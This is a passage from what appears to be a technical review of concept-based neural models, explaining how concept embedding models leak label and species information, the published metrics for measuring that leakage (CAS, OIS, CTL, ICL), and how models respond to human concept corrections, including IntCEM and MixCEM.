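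A two-number vector is enough for such a model. The first number could be 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, and the second could be 1 when the label is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The scoring function would compute the concept's probability from the first number, and the label predictor would use the second. The displayed probabilities would all be correct, but they wouldn't explain the label because the predictor wouldn't use the number they came from.

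The proof uses XOR, a task that no linear predictor can solve from clean concepts, so it doesn't show how much a CEM leaks on photographs.

### The concept alignment score

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept alignment score to test whether a vector represents its concept faithfully. Concept accuracy doesn't test this, since it evaluates only the probability. If a vector represents "white wings" well, photographs with similar vectors should match in whether the wings are white.

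The calculation takes one concept at a time. A clustering algorithm sorts the test examples into $\rho$ groups with similar vectors, which gives each example a group label $\Pi_i$. The homogeneity of the groups is

$$h_i(\rho) = 1 - \frac{H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)},$$

where $H(C_i)$ is the uncertainty about the true concept label and $H(C_i \mid \Pi_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the group is known. The score averages homogeneity over all $k$ concepts and over a set $R$ of group numbers:

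$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\rho \in R} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(\rho).$$

The researchers increased $\rho$ from 2 in steps of 50, up to the number of test examples. They clustered the logits for hard and soft CBMs. For a hybrid CBM, they treated all its unnamed units as part of every concept's representation.

For example, suppose four of eight bird photographs show white wings. If the algorithm finds two groups, each with three photographs of one kind and one of the other, homogeneity is 0.19. If the two groups separate the kinds perfectly, homogeneity is 1. If the vectors also encode species, the algorithm might find four groups, each with two birds of one species. When all birds of a species have the same wing colour, each of these groups still has a uniform concept label, so homogeneity is again 1. Splitting a uniform group further can't lower the score, so the alignment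 score doesn't detect this kind of leakage.

The table gives the published scores in percent.

| Task | No concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.65 | 99.86 | 99.92 | 98.53 | 98.79 |
| Trigonometry | 63.02 | 85.80 | 97.84 | 73.75 | 97.55 |
| Dot | 57.31 | 93.40 | 87.86 | 72.66 | 95.98 |
| CUB | 82.12 | 81.18 | 80.79 | 83.19 | 86.14 |
| CelebA | 71.66 | 74.48 | 75.56 | 77.48 | 79.47 |

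The CEM scored highest on Dot, CUB and CelebA and was close to the best on the other two tasks. The hybrid scored far lower on Trigonometry and Dot, where its unnamed units put examples with and without a concept into the same group. The score therefore falls when extra information obscures the concept. But the CEM scored 98.79 on XOR, even though its vectors provably leak.

On CUB, a network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than the hard and soft CBMs. The confidence intervals overlap, but if the score measured what concept training teaches, the CBMs should have scored clearly higher. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the network groups birds by species, and many CUB concepts occur only in particular species. Since the majority vote gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, a vector that encoded only the species could score high on every concept.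 On CelebA, where each concept is present in about half the faces, the network trained without concept labels scored lowest.

The scores are also generally high because $\rho$ goes up to the number of examples, and a group with a single photograph is always homogeneous, whatever its vector contains.

### Species and unlabelled concepts in the vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made a two-dimensional map of the CUB vectors for "white wings". Birds with and without white wings formed two separate clusters, each containing smaller ones. For randomly chosen test photographs, the photographs with the most similar "white wings" vectors mostly showed birds of the same type. The researchers concluded that the CEM had learned a hierarchy, with the concept's state at the top and the species below it, and that this was meaningful information beyond the concept label.

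By the definitions above, the smaller clusters are task leakage if they identify the species better than wing colour alone can. In that case, "white wings" may contribute to a species' score in an explanation because the concept's vector already identifies that species. The map compresses 16 numbers into two, so it can't show how much the label predictor relies on this information.

In the second analysis, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on 28 of the 112 concepts. They then used linear probes to predict each of the other 84 concepts from the trained bottleneck, which had 448 numbers in both models. The probes were right 94.33% of the time for the CEM and 91.83% for the hybrid. They took this as evidence that CEM vectors are more interpretable and useful for new tasks. The two models had identified species about equally well, so the CEM's advantage probably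 doesn't come from better information about the species.

The same result shows that vectors named after 28 concepts can reveal many others that the model had no labels for. Some of this is legitimate, because CUB concepts are correlated and even the true labels of the 28 would help to predict the rest. The experiment compared the CEM only with the hybrid, not with probes given the 28 true labels, so it can't separate such correlations from leakage. The percentages also overstate how much the vectors reveal, because most CUB concepts are absent from any one bird, so always answering "absent" would be right most of the time.

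### Impurity scores

A more direct test for inter-concept leakage is to predict one concept from the representation of another. Mahinpei and colleagues did this informally on artificial data with three independent properties. In a jointly trained CBM with all three concepts, each property's unit should have contained no information about the others, but the units predicted other properties with scores above 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers left out the third concept, the two remaining units each predicted it with a score of about 0.75. That model scored 0.999 on the task label, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two concepts.

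Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this test into the oracle impurity score (OIS). They train a small network $\psi_{ij}$ for each pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$, and enter its score in row $i$, column $j$ of a matrix $\pi(\hat c, c)$. A second matrix, $\pi(c,c)$, does the same with true labels in place of representations. The impurity score measures the difference between them:

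$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F,$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 when representations are as informative as the true labels and no more. A companion measure, the niche impurity score (NIS), looks for information spread over several concepts. It measures how well one can predict a concept from all the representations that are not strongly correlated with it.

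To test both scores, the researchers built two sets of soft values for five concepts by hand. In the pure set, a present concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one had a value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts. For example, 0.96 and 0.98 both meant "present" but stood for different combinations. Any single value therefore encoded all five concepts, while concept accuracy remained perfect. The OIS rose from 4.69% for the pure set to 22.58% for the impure set, and the NIS rose from 66.25% to 72.36%. Most of the existing measures they tried hardly changed.

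Raman and colleagues found that both scores can miss an encoder's dependence on irrelevant pixels. On their images of squares and triangles, encoders that depended heavily on such pixels got the same good scores as encoders that didn't. The scores compare representations with concept labels, so they don't measure which part of the image the encoder used. Researchers still use them, including Galliamov and colleagues in 2026.

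### Leakage scores based on mutual information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, criticised the OIS for ignoring the task label, which they considered the main destination of leaked information. Its results also varied between evaluations, because each one trains new networks, over 12,000 of them for the 112 concepts of CUB. They proposed two scores that follow the definitions of leakage more closely. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

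$$\mathrm{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the earlier example, where a concept's vector leaked 0.5 of the label's 0.81 bits, that concept's term would be 0.62. Negative differences count as zero because they indicate that the model learned the concept badly. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) averages a similar difference over all pairs of concepts:

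$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad N(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the mutual information between two quantities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Parisini and colleagues estimated these quantities from the distances between neighbouring examples. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a smoother estimate of the CTL as a training penalty.

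No one knows the true amount of leakage in a trained model, so Parisini and colleagues validated the scores indirectly. They gave each model the true values of all concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. A large gap suggests that the model relies on information that the true values lack. For example, two soft CBMs trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes had perfect concept and task accuracy. When given the true concepts, one showed no gap, while the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, fell 67 percentage points short. Both new scores correctly identified the leakier model in this pair and in two others, while the OIS was too uncertain to tell which model leaked more.

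The scores were also close to zero for hard CBMs, but the OIS was not. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction, although Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments with random concepts suggest that many hard concepts together may still leak information.

Finally, they trained soft and logit CBMs with different weights on the concept loss and correlated each score with the accuracy gap.

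| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial table, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
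| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. The ICL's correlation was significant on five datasets and slightly lower than the OIS's on three. The evidence is therefore stronger for the CTL, which measures task leakage.

Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear predictor a task it couldn't express increased it in seven of nine. CEMs also have their largest accuracy lead over soft CBMs under these conditions.

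### A measure that takes all concepts into account

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, count only information about the label that remains when all the true concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The estimated leakage is the difference in average loss between two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts together with the model's representations. Under this definition, leakage is zero whenever the concepts fully determine the label, as they do on XOR, because $H(y \mid c)$ is then zero.

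The table compares the measures' exact values when both concepts have the two-number XOR vectors described earlier, in which one number encodes the concept and the other encodes the label.

| Measure | These vectors | Vectors without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Concept alignment score | 1 | 1 |
| OIS | 0.71 | 0 |
| CTL | 1 | 0 |
| ICL | 1 | 0 |
| Leakage given all true concepts | 0 bits | 0 bits |

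The zero in the last row means that the vectors contain no information about the label beyond what the two true concepts provide. The CTL and ICL are high because each vector contains information about the other concept. On Dot, by contrast, the true concepts leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. A model with 97.13% accuracy can leave at most about 0.19 bits, so the CEM's vectors must leak at least 0.62 bits even by Makonnen and colleagues' definition.

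Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much information outside the concepts entered the representations. The estimates mostly fell when they reduced this information. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable of the three classifiers they tried. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates. In a first test with trained soft CBMs, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose. They did not test the measure on real data or on CEMs.

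### Leakage in trained CEMs

Applying the CTL to a CEM's vectors is difficult because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions. Subtracting an estimate for a single concept label from one for a vector of 16 numbers would mix leakage with estimation error. Parisini and colleagues therefore left out the subtraction and measured the average information in the mixed vectors $\hat{\mathbf c}_i$ about the label:

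$$\tilde I^{(CT)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{I(\hat{\mathbf c}_i; y)}{H(y)}.$$

This number can be used to compare CEMs, but it doesn't directly measure the amount of leakage in any of them. CEMs with higher values had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy was not related to either the values or task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues concluded that CEMs owe their task accuracy largely to leakage. They also cite the 2022 finding that accuracy on CUB stays almost the same when up to 90% of the concepts are missing.

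Next, they measured how much information each vector carries about its own concept and about the others. Raising the weight on the concept loss and the rate of random interventions during training made the vectors more informative about their own concepts, as intended, but information about other concepts rose almost in parallel. Meanwhile, the CTL and ICL of the concept probabilities fell. This suggests that stronger concept training reduces leakage in the probabilities that users see but leaves other concepts' information in the vectors that the label predictor uses. Part of the rise may be legitimate where concepts are correlated, as on CUB, since a vector that represents "black wings" better also carries more information about "black beak", but correlation doesn't explain the rise on the shape datasets with independent concepts.

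*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives CTL and ICL values for several kinds of model, each trained once with concepts from a discovery method.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The CEM's leakage scores are almost twice those of the plain CBM. The probabilistic CBM has the highest scores, although its original training scheme doesn't use the task loss to train the concept vectors. The ECBM, an energy-based model, shows almost no leakage, but only because its label prediction bypasses the concepts and uses the image directly. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that concepts explain the prediction. These scores come from a single training run, and the paper describes them as measures of predicted concepts, so they may be weak evidence about the CEM's vectors.

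Parisini and colleagues also describe alignment leakage, a form of task leakage that can arise from RandInt, the random interventions used to train CEMs. They call a vector aligned if it matches the true concept label, so the "present" vector is aligned when the concept is present and the "absent" vector when it is absent. A random intervention trains only the aligned vector to help predict the task label. Alignment leakage occurs if aligned vectors become better at predicting that label. A person who corrects "large" then gives the label predictor information about the species beyond the fact that the bird is large, because the correction selects the vector with more of that information.

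Their score for this effect measures how much more the aligned vectors reveal about the label than the unaligned ones, and adds the differences for "present" and "absent" vectors:

$$\tilde I^{(\text{align})} = \sum_{s \in \{+,-\}} \Big[\tilde I^{(CT)}\big(\hat{\mathbf c}^{\,s}_{\text{aligned}}, y\big) - \tilde I^{(CT)}\big(\hat{\mathbf c}^{\,s}_{\text{unaligned}}, y\big)\Big].$$

The score lies between −2 and 2, and zero means no alignment leakage. It was clearly above zero on CUB and the artificial tabular dataset, and it was higher when the concept loss had more weight and random interventions were more frequent. Parisini and colleagues found no alignment leakage on the two shape datasets or the skin lesion dataset.

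The effect undermines a common check on concept models. A plain CBM that leaks often gets worse when a person supplies the true concepts, so Parisini and colleagues could use this drop to validate their leakage scores. A CEM with severe leakage can respond well to the same corrections, so a good response doesn't show that its vectors are free of leakage. The validation on plain CBMs therefore doesn't carry over to CEMs, whose scores have no comparable outside check.

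## What happens when a person corrects a concept?

With concept interventions, someone who can see that a bird is large but doesn't know its species can improve the model's prediction. Researchers also use interventions to test whether a model's labels become more accurate as it receives more true concept values, a property Espinosa Zarlenga calls intervenability. Koh and colleagues' network that predicted concepts only as a side task would fail this test, because changing its concepts has no effect on its label.

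The test covers only the step from concepts to label, so a model could respond well to corrections even if its own concept predictions were poor.

### How researchers simulate corrections

In the experiments on CEMs, a computer program takes the place of the expert. For each test photograph, it picks some concepts at random, replaces their predicted probabilities with the labels recorded in the dataset, and has the model predict the species again. Repeating this with more and more concepts gives a curve of task accuracy against the number of corrections. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model five times and gave all models in a round the same random selection of concepts, so that no model received easier corrections than another.

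On the CUB bird photographs, the program corrects concepts in groups. The 112 concepts form 28 groups of mutually exclusive attributes, such as the possible wing colours. If the program corrected only "white wings", the model might still give "brown wings" a probability of 0.8. Correcting the whole group is like a birdwatcher answering one question about wing colour, so correcting a quarter of the groups means answering seven questions.

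Unlike a real birdwatcher, the program knows the dataset's label even when the photograph doesn't show the property, such as the colour of a hidden tail. The full list of 112 labels is also enough to identify the species, so a program could look the species up without the photograph. A model should therefore at least reach near-perfect accuracy on CUB after all corrections. The early part of the curve, where a few answers still leave many species possible, is more informative about the model. The curves show what well-informed corrections can achieve, but only experiments with real users can show how often people would supply them.

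### Correct and wrong corrections

The 2022 experiments compared CEMs with hard, soft and hybrid concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on CUB and on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces whose six concepts don't determine the label. Corrections clearly improved the CEM on both datasets. They had little effect on the hybrid CBM, although its bottleneck was as wide as the CEM's. The hybrid started out accurate but fell behind even the plain CBMs after several corrections. Passing logits instead of probabilities didn't solve the problem, and neither did training with RandInt, the random corrections used to train CEMs.

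The CEM responded much less to corrections when it was trained without RandInt. With RandInt, it overtook the plain CBMs on CelebA once the program had set a large share of the concepts. The training therefore has to include corrections for the CEM to respond strongly, even though each concept has a "present" and an "absent" vector.

On CUB, however, plain CBMs often gained more from correct values than CEMs did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published these results as curves, but a similar comparison they ran in 2023 includes exact figures. The table gives task accuracy in percent after random corrections.

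| Task | Share corrected | Independent CBM | Joint soft CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | 60.3 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| | 25% | 80.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| | 50% | 92.2 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| | 75% | 97.0 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| | All | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | None | 44.8 | 59.7 | 75.5 |
| | All | 69.5 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| CelebA | None | 24.3 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| | 50% | 27.8 | 27.2 | 38.8 |
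| | All | 29.4 | 29.4 | 48.1 |

The CEM starts well ahead on CUB, but both plain models overtake it once half the groups are correct. The independent CBM improves most, probably because its label predictor learned from true concept labels, so each correction makes its input more like its training data. Correcting every concept makes the CEM's input unlike its training data, because RandInt corrects an average of 28 of the 112 concepts in each training step and almost never more than half. Another plain model, a sequentially trained CBM, reached only 82.8% with all concepts corrected.

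When the concepts are incomplete, the CEM stays ahead of the plain models. On CelebA, knowing the six true labels still leaves up to four possible classes, and the plain models stop improving at about 29%. The CEM reaches 48.1% with the same six labels. The difference must come from information in its vectors about the two attributes that have no concept labels. This information counts as leakage because the concepts themselves don't carry it, and here it makes the corrected model more useful.

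In a further test in 2022, the program set concepts to deliberately wrong values. The hard and soft CBMs quickly lost accuracy. The CEM lost little accuracy with a few errors but more as the errors increased, while the hybrid hardly changed. The pattern was the same with a smaller image network.

### Is tolerance of mistakes a strength?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this tolerance as an advantage, since experts make mistakes too. They suggest that the vector selected by a wrong correction still carries information about the species, which the label predictor can use. With a linear label predictor, it is possible to separate the part of a concept's contribution that a correction can change from the part that it can't. Let $w$ be the predictor's weights for one concept and one species. After a correction, the concept contributes

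$$w \cdot \frac{\hat{\mathbf c}^+ + \hat{\mathbf c}^-}{2} \;\pm\; w \cdot \frac{\hat{\mathbf c}^+ - \hat{\mathbf c}^-}{2},$$

with a plus sign if the person sets the concept to "present" and a minus sign if they set it to "absent". The first term depends on the photograph and is the same whatever the person enters. In the earlier example with two photographs, setting "large" to 1 or 0 made it contribute 2 or −1 to the "raven" score for the first photograph, and 0 or −1 for the second. The first term is therefore 0.5 for one photograph and −0.5 for the other. In a plain CBM, it is the same constant for every photograph, so it can't carry any information about the bird.

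If the first terms alone identified the species, wrong corrections would do no harm, but correct ones wouldn't help either. The hybrid CBM comes close to this extreme, because its unnamed units play the same role. The CEM lies in between: it improves with correct values, so its label depends on the second term, but its tolerance of errors suggests that the first also matters.

The CEM's tolerance may come partly from overlap in the information the 28 groups carry, since the other 27 may still identify the bird if one is wrong. But overlap alone doesn't explain the CEM's advantage, because plain CBMs have the same overlapping concepts and lose accuracy faster.

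Whether a model should tolerate wrong corrections depends on their purpose. If a user enters a wrong value by accident, it helps that the model still finds the right species. But the same tolerance is evidence against the claim that the concepts explain the label. Suppose a user sets "white wings" to "absent" and adjusts the other wing colours to match, and the model still names a white-winged species. The label must then depend on other concepts or on information that the correction didn't remove. Accuracy after wrong corrections doesn't distinguish these cases, and a model that ignored the user altogether would score best. It would be more informative to test whether the new label fits the altered concepts.

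### Training a model for corrections

The intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces RandInt's isolated random corrections with sequences of corrections. It adds a small network, called the policy, that selects the next concept to ask about. A training step on CUB works as follows:

1. The training program corrects each group of concepts with probability 0.25.
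2. It draws a number $T$ of further corrections. The maximum for $T$ rises from 2 to 6 during training.
3. The policy receives the current bottleneck and a record of which groups are already correct. It assigns a probability to each group, and the program samples one and sets it to its true labels. This happens $T$ times.
4. The label predictor computes the species before and after these $T$ corrections, and the task loss penalizes errors in both predictions.

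If $\mathcal L_0$ and $\mathcal L_T$ are the cross-entropy losses of the two predictions, the task loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\mathcal L_0 + \gamma^T \mathcal L_T}{1 + \gamma^T}.$$

With the usual setting of $\gamma = 1.1$, the final prediction has 52% of the weight after one further correction and 64% after six. Errors after a long sequence of corrections therefore carry a larger penalty.

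A second loss trains the policy to imitate an ideal questioner called Skyline. At each step, Skyline tries every possible correction and selects the one that most raises the probability of the true species. It needs to know the species, so it works only with labelled data. The policy learns to predict Skyline's choice without seeing the species label. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{roll}}\, \mathcal L_{\text{roll}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\, \mathcal L_{\text{concept}},$$

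where $\mathcal L_{\text{roll}}$ is the average cross-entropy between Skyline's choices and the policy's probabilities, and $\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$ is the usual concept loss. The program samples groups in a way that lets gradients pass through, so the task loss also trains the policy.

The experiments compared the learned policy with random selection and with CooP, an earlier method. CooP favours concepts that the model is uncertain about and whose correction is likely to change the probability of the current label. The table gives task accuracy in percent.

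| Task | Share corrected | CEM, random | CEM, CooP | IntCEM, random | IntCEM, CooP | IntCEM, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 25% | 84.1 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| | 50% | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| | All | 96.8 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CelebA | 25% | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| | 50% | 38.8 | 46.5 | 52.0 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| | All | 48.1 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

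When a person answers seven questions on CUB, choosing the questions with CooP adds 5.0 percentage points to an ordinary CEM's accuracy, about as much as the 4.4 points that IntCEM's training adds with random questions. Using both adds 10.6 points. IntCEM also beats the plain CBMs that had overtaken the CEM. Among these, the independent CBM reached 92.2% after half the corrections and 99.0% after all of them. On CUB with only 22 concepts, IntCEM reaches 96.5% when all 22 are correct, compared with 91.5% for the CEM.

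The evidence for the learned policy itself is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe its choices as equal to or better than CooP's, but in their table it is slightly behind on CUB and clearly behind on CelebA. It did better than CooP on a task of adding handwritten digits, and it selects questions faster, taking about 40% less time on CUB. They also trained an IntCEM on random sequences, without the policy. Removing the policy from training made very little difference on CUB, where this version responded to random corrections almost as well as the full model. It made a large difference on CelebA, where this version reached only 53.4% with all concepts correct, compared with 70.0% for the full model.

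The policy often selected the bird's size or the colour of its upperparts as the first question, but this choice varied considerably between training runs. Several concepts may be equally useful at a given point, so the order of the questions does not reliably show which concepts matter most for identifying the species.

IntCEM also has drawbacks. One pass through the CUB training data took about 60% longer than for a CEM. Without corrections, IntCEM was 78.0% accurate on CUB and the CEM 79.0%, but giving more weight to the policy loss made IntCEM's concept predictions worse. The CEM scored 94.5 at ranking photographs by concept, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. IntCEM scored 93.4 with the lowest weight and 89.6 with the highest. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a model trained to depend on corrections can tolerate more mistakes before it receives them. A user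 who makes no corrections would then see a less accurate explanation.

IntCEM also loses the CEM's tolerance of wrong corrections. Its accuracy dropped sharply after a few deliberately wrong ones, and dropped further when the learned policy chose which concepts to correct. This may be because the policy is meant to pick the concepts that most influence the label, and training supplied only true values for them.

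IntCEM depends more on corrections than the CEM does, but it also had more leakage on four of five tasks, as measured by the oracle impurity score, which captures information about other concepts. On CUB, the score was 45.9% for IntCEM, 42.5% for the CEM and 21.0% for a soft CBM. The CelebA result also suggests leakage. Given the true values of six attributes, IntCEM has only two left to determine, neither of which has a concept label. Its accuracy of 70.0% therefore means that it gets both right for 70% of the faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations, but warn that it could make them harder to interpret.

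Applying the same training to plain CBMs with soft concepts brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. As with RandInt, the task loss can't reach a plain CBM's encoder through a corrected concept.

### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Corrections should be most useful when the model performs poorly on an input that a person can still read, such as a noisy x-ray. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs often fail in this situation. They added "salt and pepper" noise to test images, randomly changing up to 10% of the colour values to the maximum or minimum, and then corrected the concepts as before.

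On CUB, the noise cut a soft CBM's accuracy from 71.0% to 14.4%, but with all concepts correct it reached 98.0% on both clean and noisy photographs. The noise no longer matters in that case because the label predictor receives only the correct concepts, as zeros and ones. By contrast, a model with a direct channel from the image network to the label, which bypasses the concepts, was 88.1% accurate on clean photographs and 50.3% on noisy ones, even with all concepts correct.

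CEMs have no separate channel, but they also remained much less accurate on noisy photographs after every concept was corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A correction selects one of a concept's two vectors, but the model has computed both from the noisy photograph. Species information that helps on clean photographs can then cause the label predictor to make errors, and no correction removes it. On two-dimensional maps of the CEM's bottleneck, clean and noisy photographs formed separate clusters even when all concepts were correct.

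The remedy is a model called MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed "present" vector $\bar{\mathbf c}_i^+$ and a fixed "absent" vector $\bar{\mathbf c}_i^-$, learned in training and the same for every photograph. To each it adds a residual $r_i^\pm(x)$, a vector computed from the photograph:

$$\mathbf c_i^\pm = \bar{\mathbf c}_i^\pm + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^\pm(x).$$

Here $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. The residual disappears at a probability of 0.5, but about 53% of it remains at 0.1 and about 92% at 0.01. The model then mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors as a CEM does.

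The scaling is useful because noise made concept predictions more uncertain on average. It still uses the model's own prediction after a person corrects a concept. The corrected probability is exactly 0 or 1, so if the scaling used it, every correction would let through the full residual, including the misleading part. If the model is uncertain about every concept and a person corrects them all, MixCEM's bottleneck contains only fixed vectors and, like a plain CBM's, no longer depends on the photograph.

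A network can also be confidently wrong about an unusual input, in which case most of the residual remains. MixCEM therefore adjusts its concept probabilities on validation data after training, so that they reflect its actual error rate more closely. During training, it also removes residuals at random, and the loss has an additional term for predicting the label from the fixed vectors alone, selected by the true concept labels:

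$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(g(x))\big) + \lambda_c\, \mathcal L_{\text{concept}}(c, \hat p) + \lambda_p\, \mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(\bar{\mathbf c})\big).$$

This term pushes the model to store as much information about the species as possible in the fixed vectors, where noise can't affect it.

As a minimum standard, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues required a model to be at least as accurate, after any set of corrections, as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. They approximated that guess with a small network trained on true concept labels. On noisy images, MixCEM was close to or above this standard on four of six tasks. It fell short on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and briefly on CelebA. No other model designed for incomplete concepts met the standard as consistently. The largest improvement was on photographs of animals with only nine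 concepts, where MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's and 41% better than IntCEM's.

MixCEM also led the CEM and IntCEM when the test images were reduced to a quarter of their original size, by up to about 20 percentage points with all concepts correct. On clean images, it responded to corrections at least as well as IntCEM, without the computationally intensive training sequences. Its accuracy without corrections was close to the CEM's, at 76.5% versus 76.7% on CUB and 89.9% versus 91.1% on the animal photographs with all 85 concepts.

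MixCEM was still inaccurate on unfamiliar images when no one corrected its concepts. With 5% noise on the 22-concept version of CUB, its accuracy before corrections was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. In another test, each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. With all 112 concepts and no corrections, soft, hybrid and probabilistic CBMs did better on the new backgrounds than MixCEM did.

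One of the 2025 experiments also shows the limits of interventions as a test. With the weight of the concept loss set to zero, MixCEM still became much more accurate when given true concept values, as long as the loss included the term for the fixed vectors. That term uses the true labels to select the vectors, so it trains the label predictor on what each concept implies without training the encoder to recognise the concept. A large gain in accuracy after corrections therefore shows that the label predictor uses the values it receives. Researchers have to measure separately whether the model's own concept values are right.

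The simulated expert is also less realistic on CIFAR-10, which has no human concept labels. Its "true" labels record whether a score from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, is above the median for the dataset. A person looking at one image can't know that median. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute MixCEM's weaker results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA to noisy concept labels. They also expect MixCEM to fail when an image is so degraded that the expert can't recognise a concept either. Nobody can then correct that concept, and its residual may still mislead the label predictor.

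## Should the extra information be removed, controlled or accepted?

MixCEM limits the extra information in a concept's vector when the model is uncertain about that concept. Other researchers want to remove it entirely because they think it defeats the purpose of explaining a prediction through concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that a model needs some of it whenever the named concepts don't determine the label. The dispute is partly about how models with this extra information behave when people correct them, and partly about what a user needs from an explanation.

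### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies. Its concepts are properties that doctors routinely read from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. During training, the model can learn to encode this missing information in its value for "grade", because this makes its recommendations more accurate.

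Parisini and colleagues conclude that a clinician can neither supervise such a model nor safely correct it. The argument about supervision has three steps:

1. A clinician can check the reasoning behind a recommendation only by tracing it to the concept values on display.
2. The recommendation also depends on information about metastases, which the displayed concepts do not name.
3. The clinician therefore can't reconstruct the reasoning.

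The argument about corrections is similar:

1. A correction is safe only if it changes the recommendation in the way that the concept's medical meaning implies.
2. The representation of "grade" also contains information about metastases, and a correction can alter or erase it.
3. Correcting the grade can therefore change the recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with grade.

The supervision argument depends on what "interpretable" means. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if the values of meaningful concepts uniquely determine its output. By that definition, a model with leakage is not interpretable. A CEM also fails the definition, because it can give different recommendations for two patients with identical concept probabilities.

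The argument about corrections is weaker, because its second step describes only a possible outcome. Leaky plain CBMs often get worse when a person supplies true concept values, but CEMs trained with RandInt usually improve. Corrections that help on average could still harm some patients, so this evidence doesn't fully answer the worry.

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to test the concepts before building a model by training several classifiers on the true concept labels, from a linear one to more complex ones. If even the complex classifiers predict the task label poorly, the concepts are incomplete. If no more concept labels are available, Parisini and colleagues would then conclude that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based model. They also think CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

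### Removing the information concept by concept

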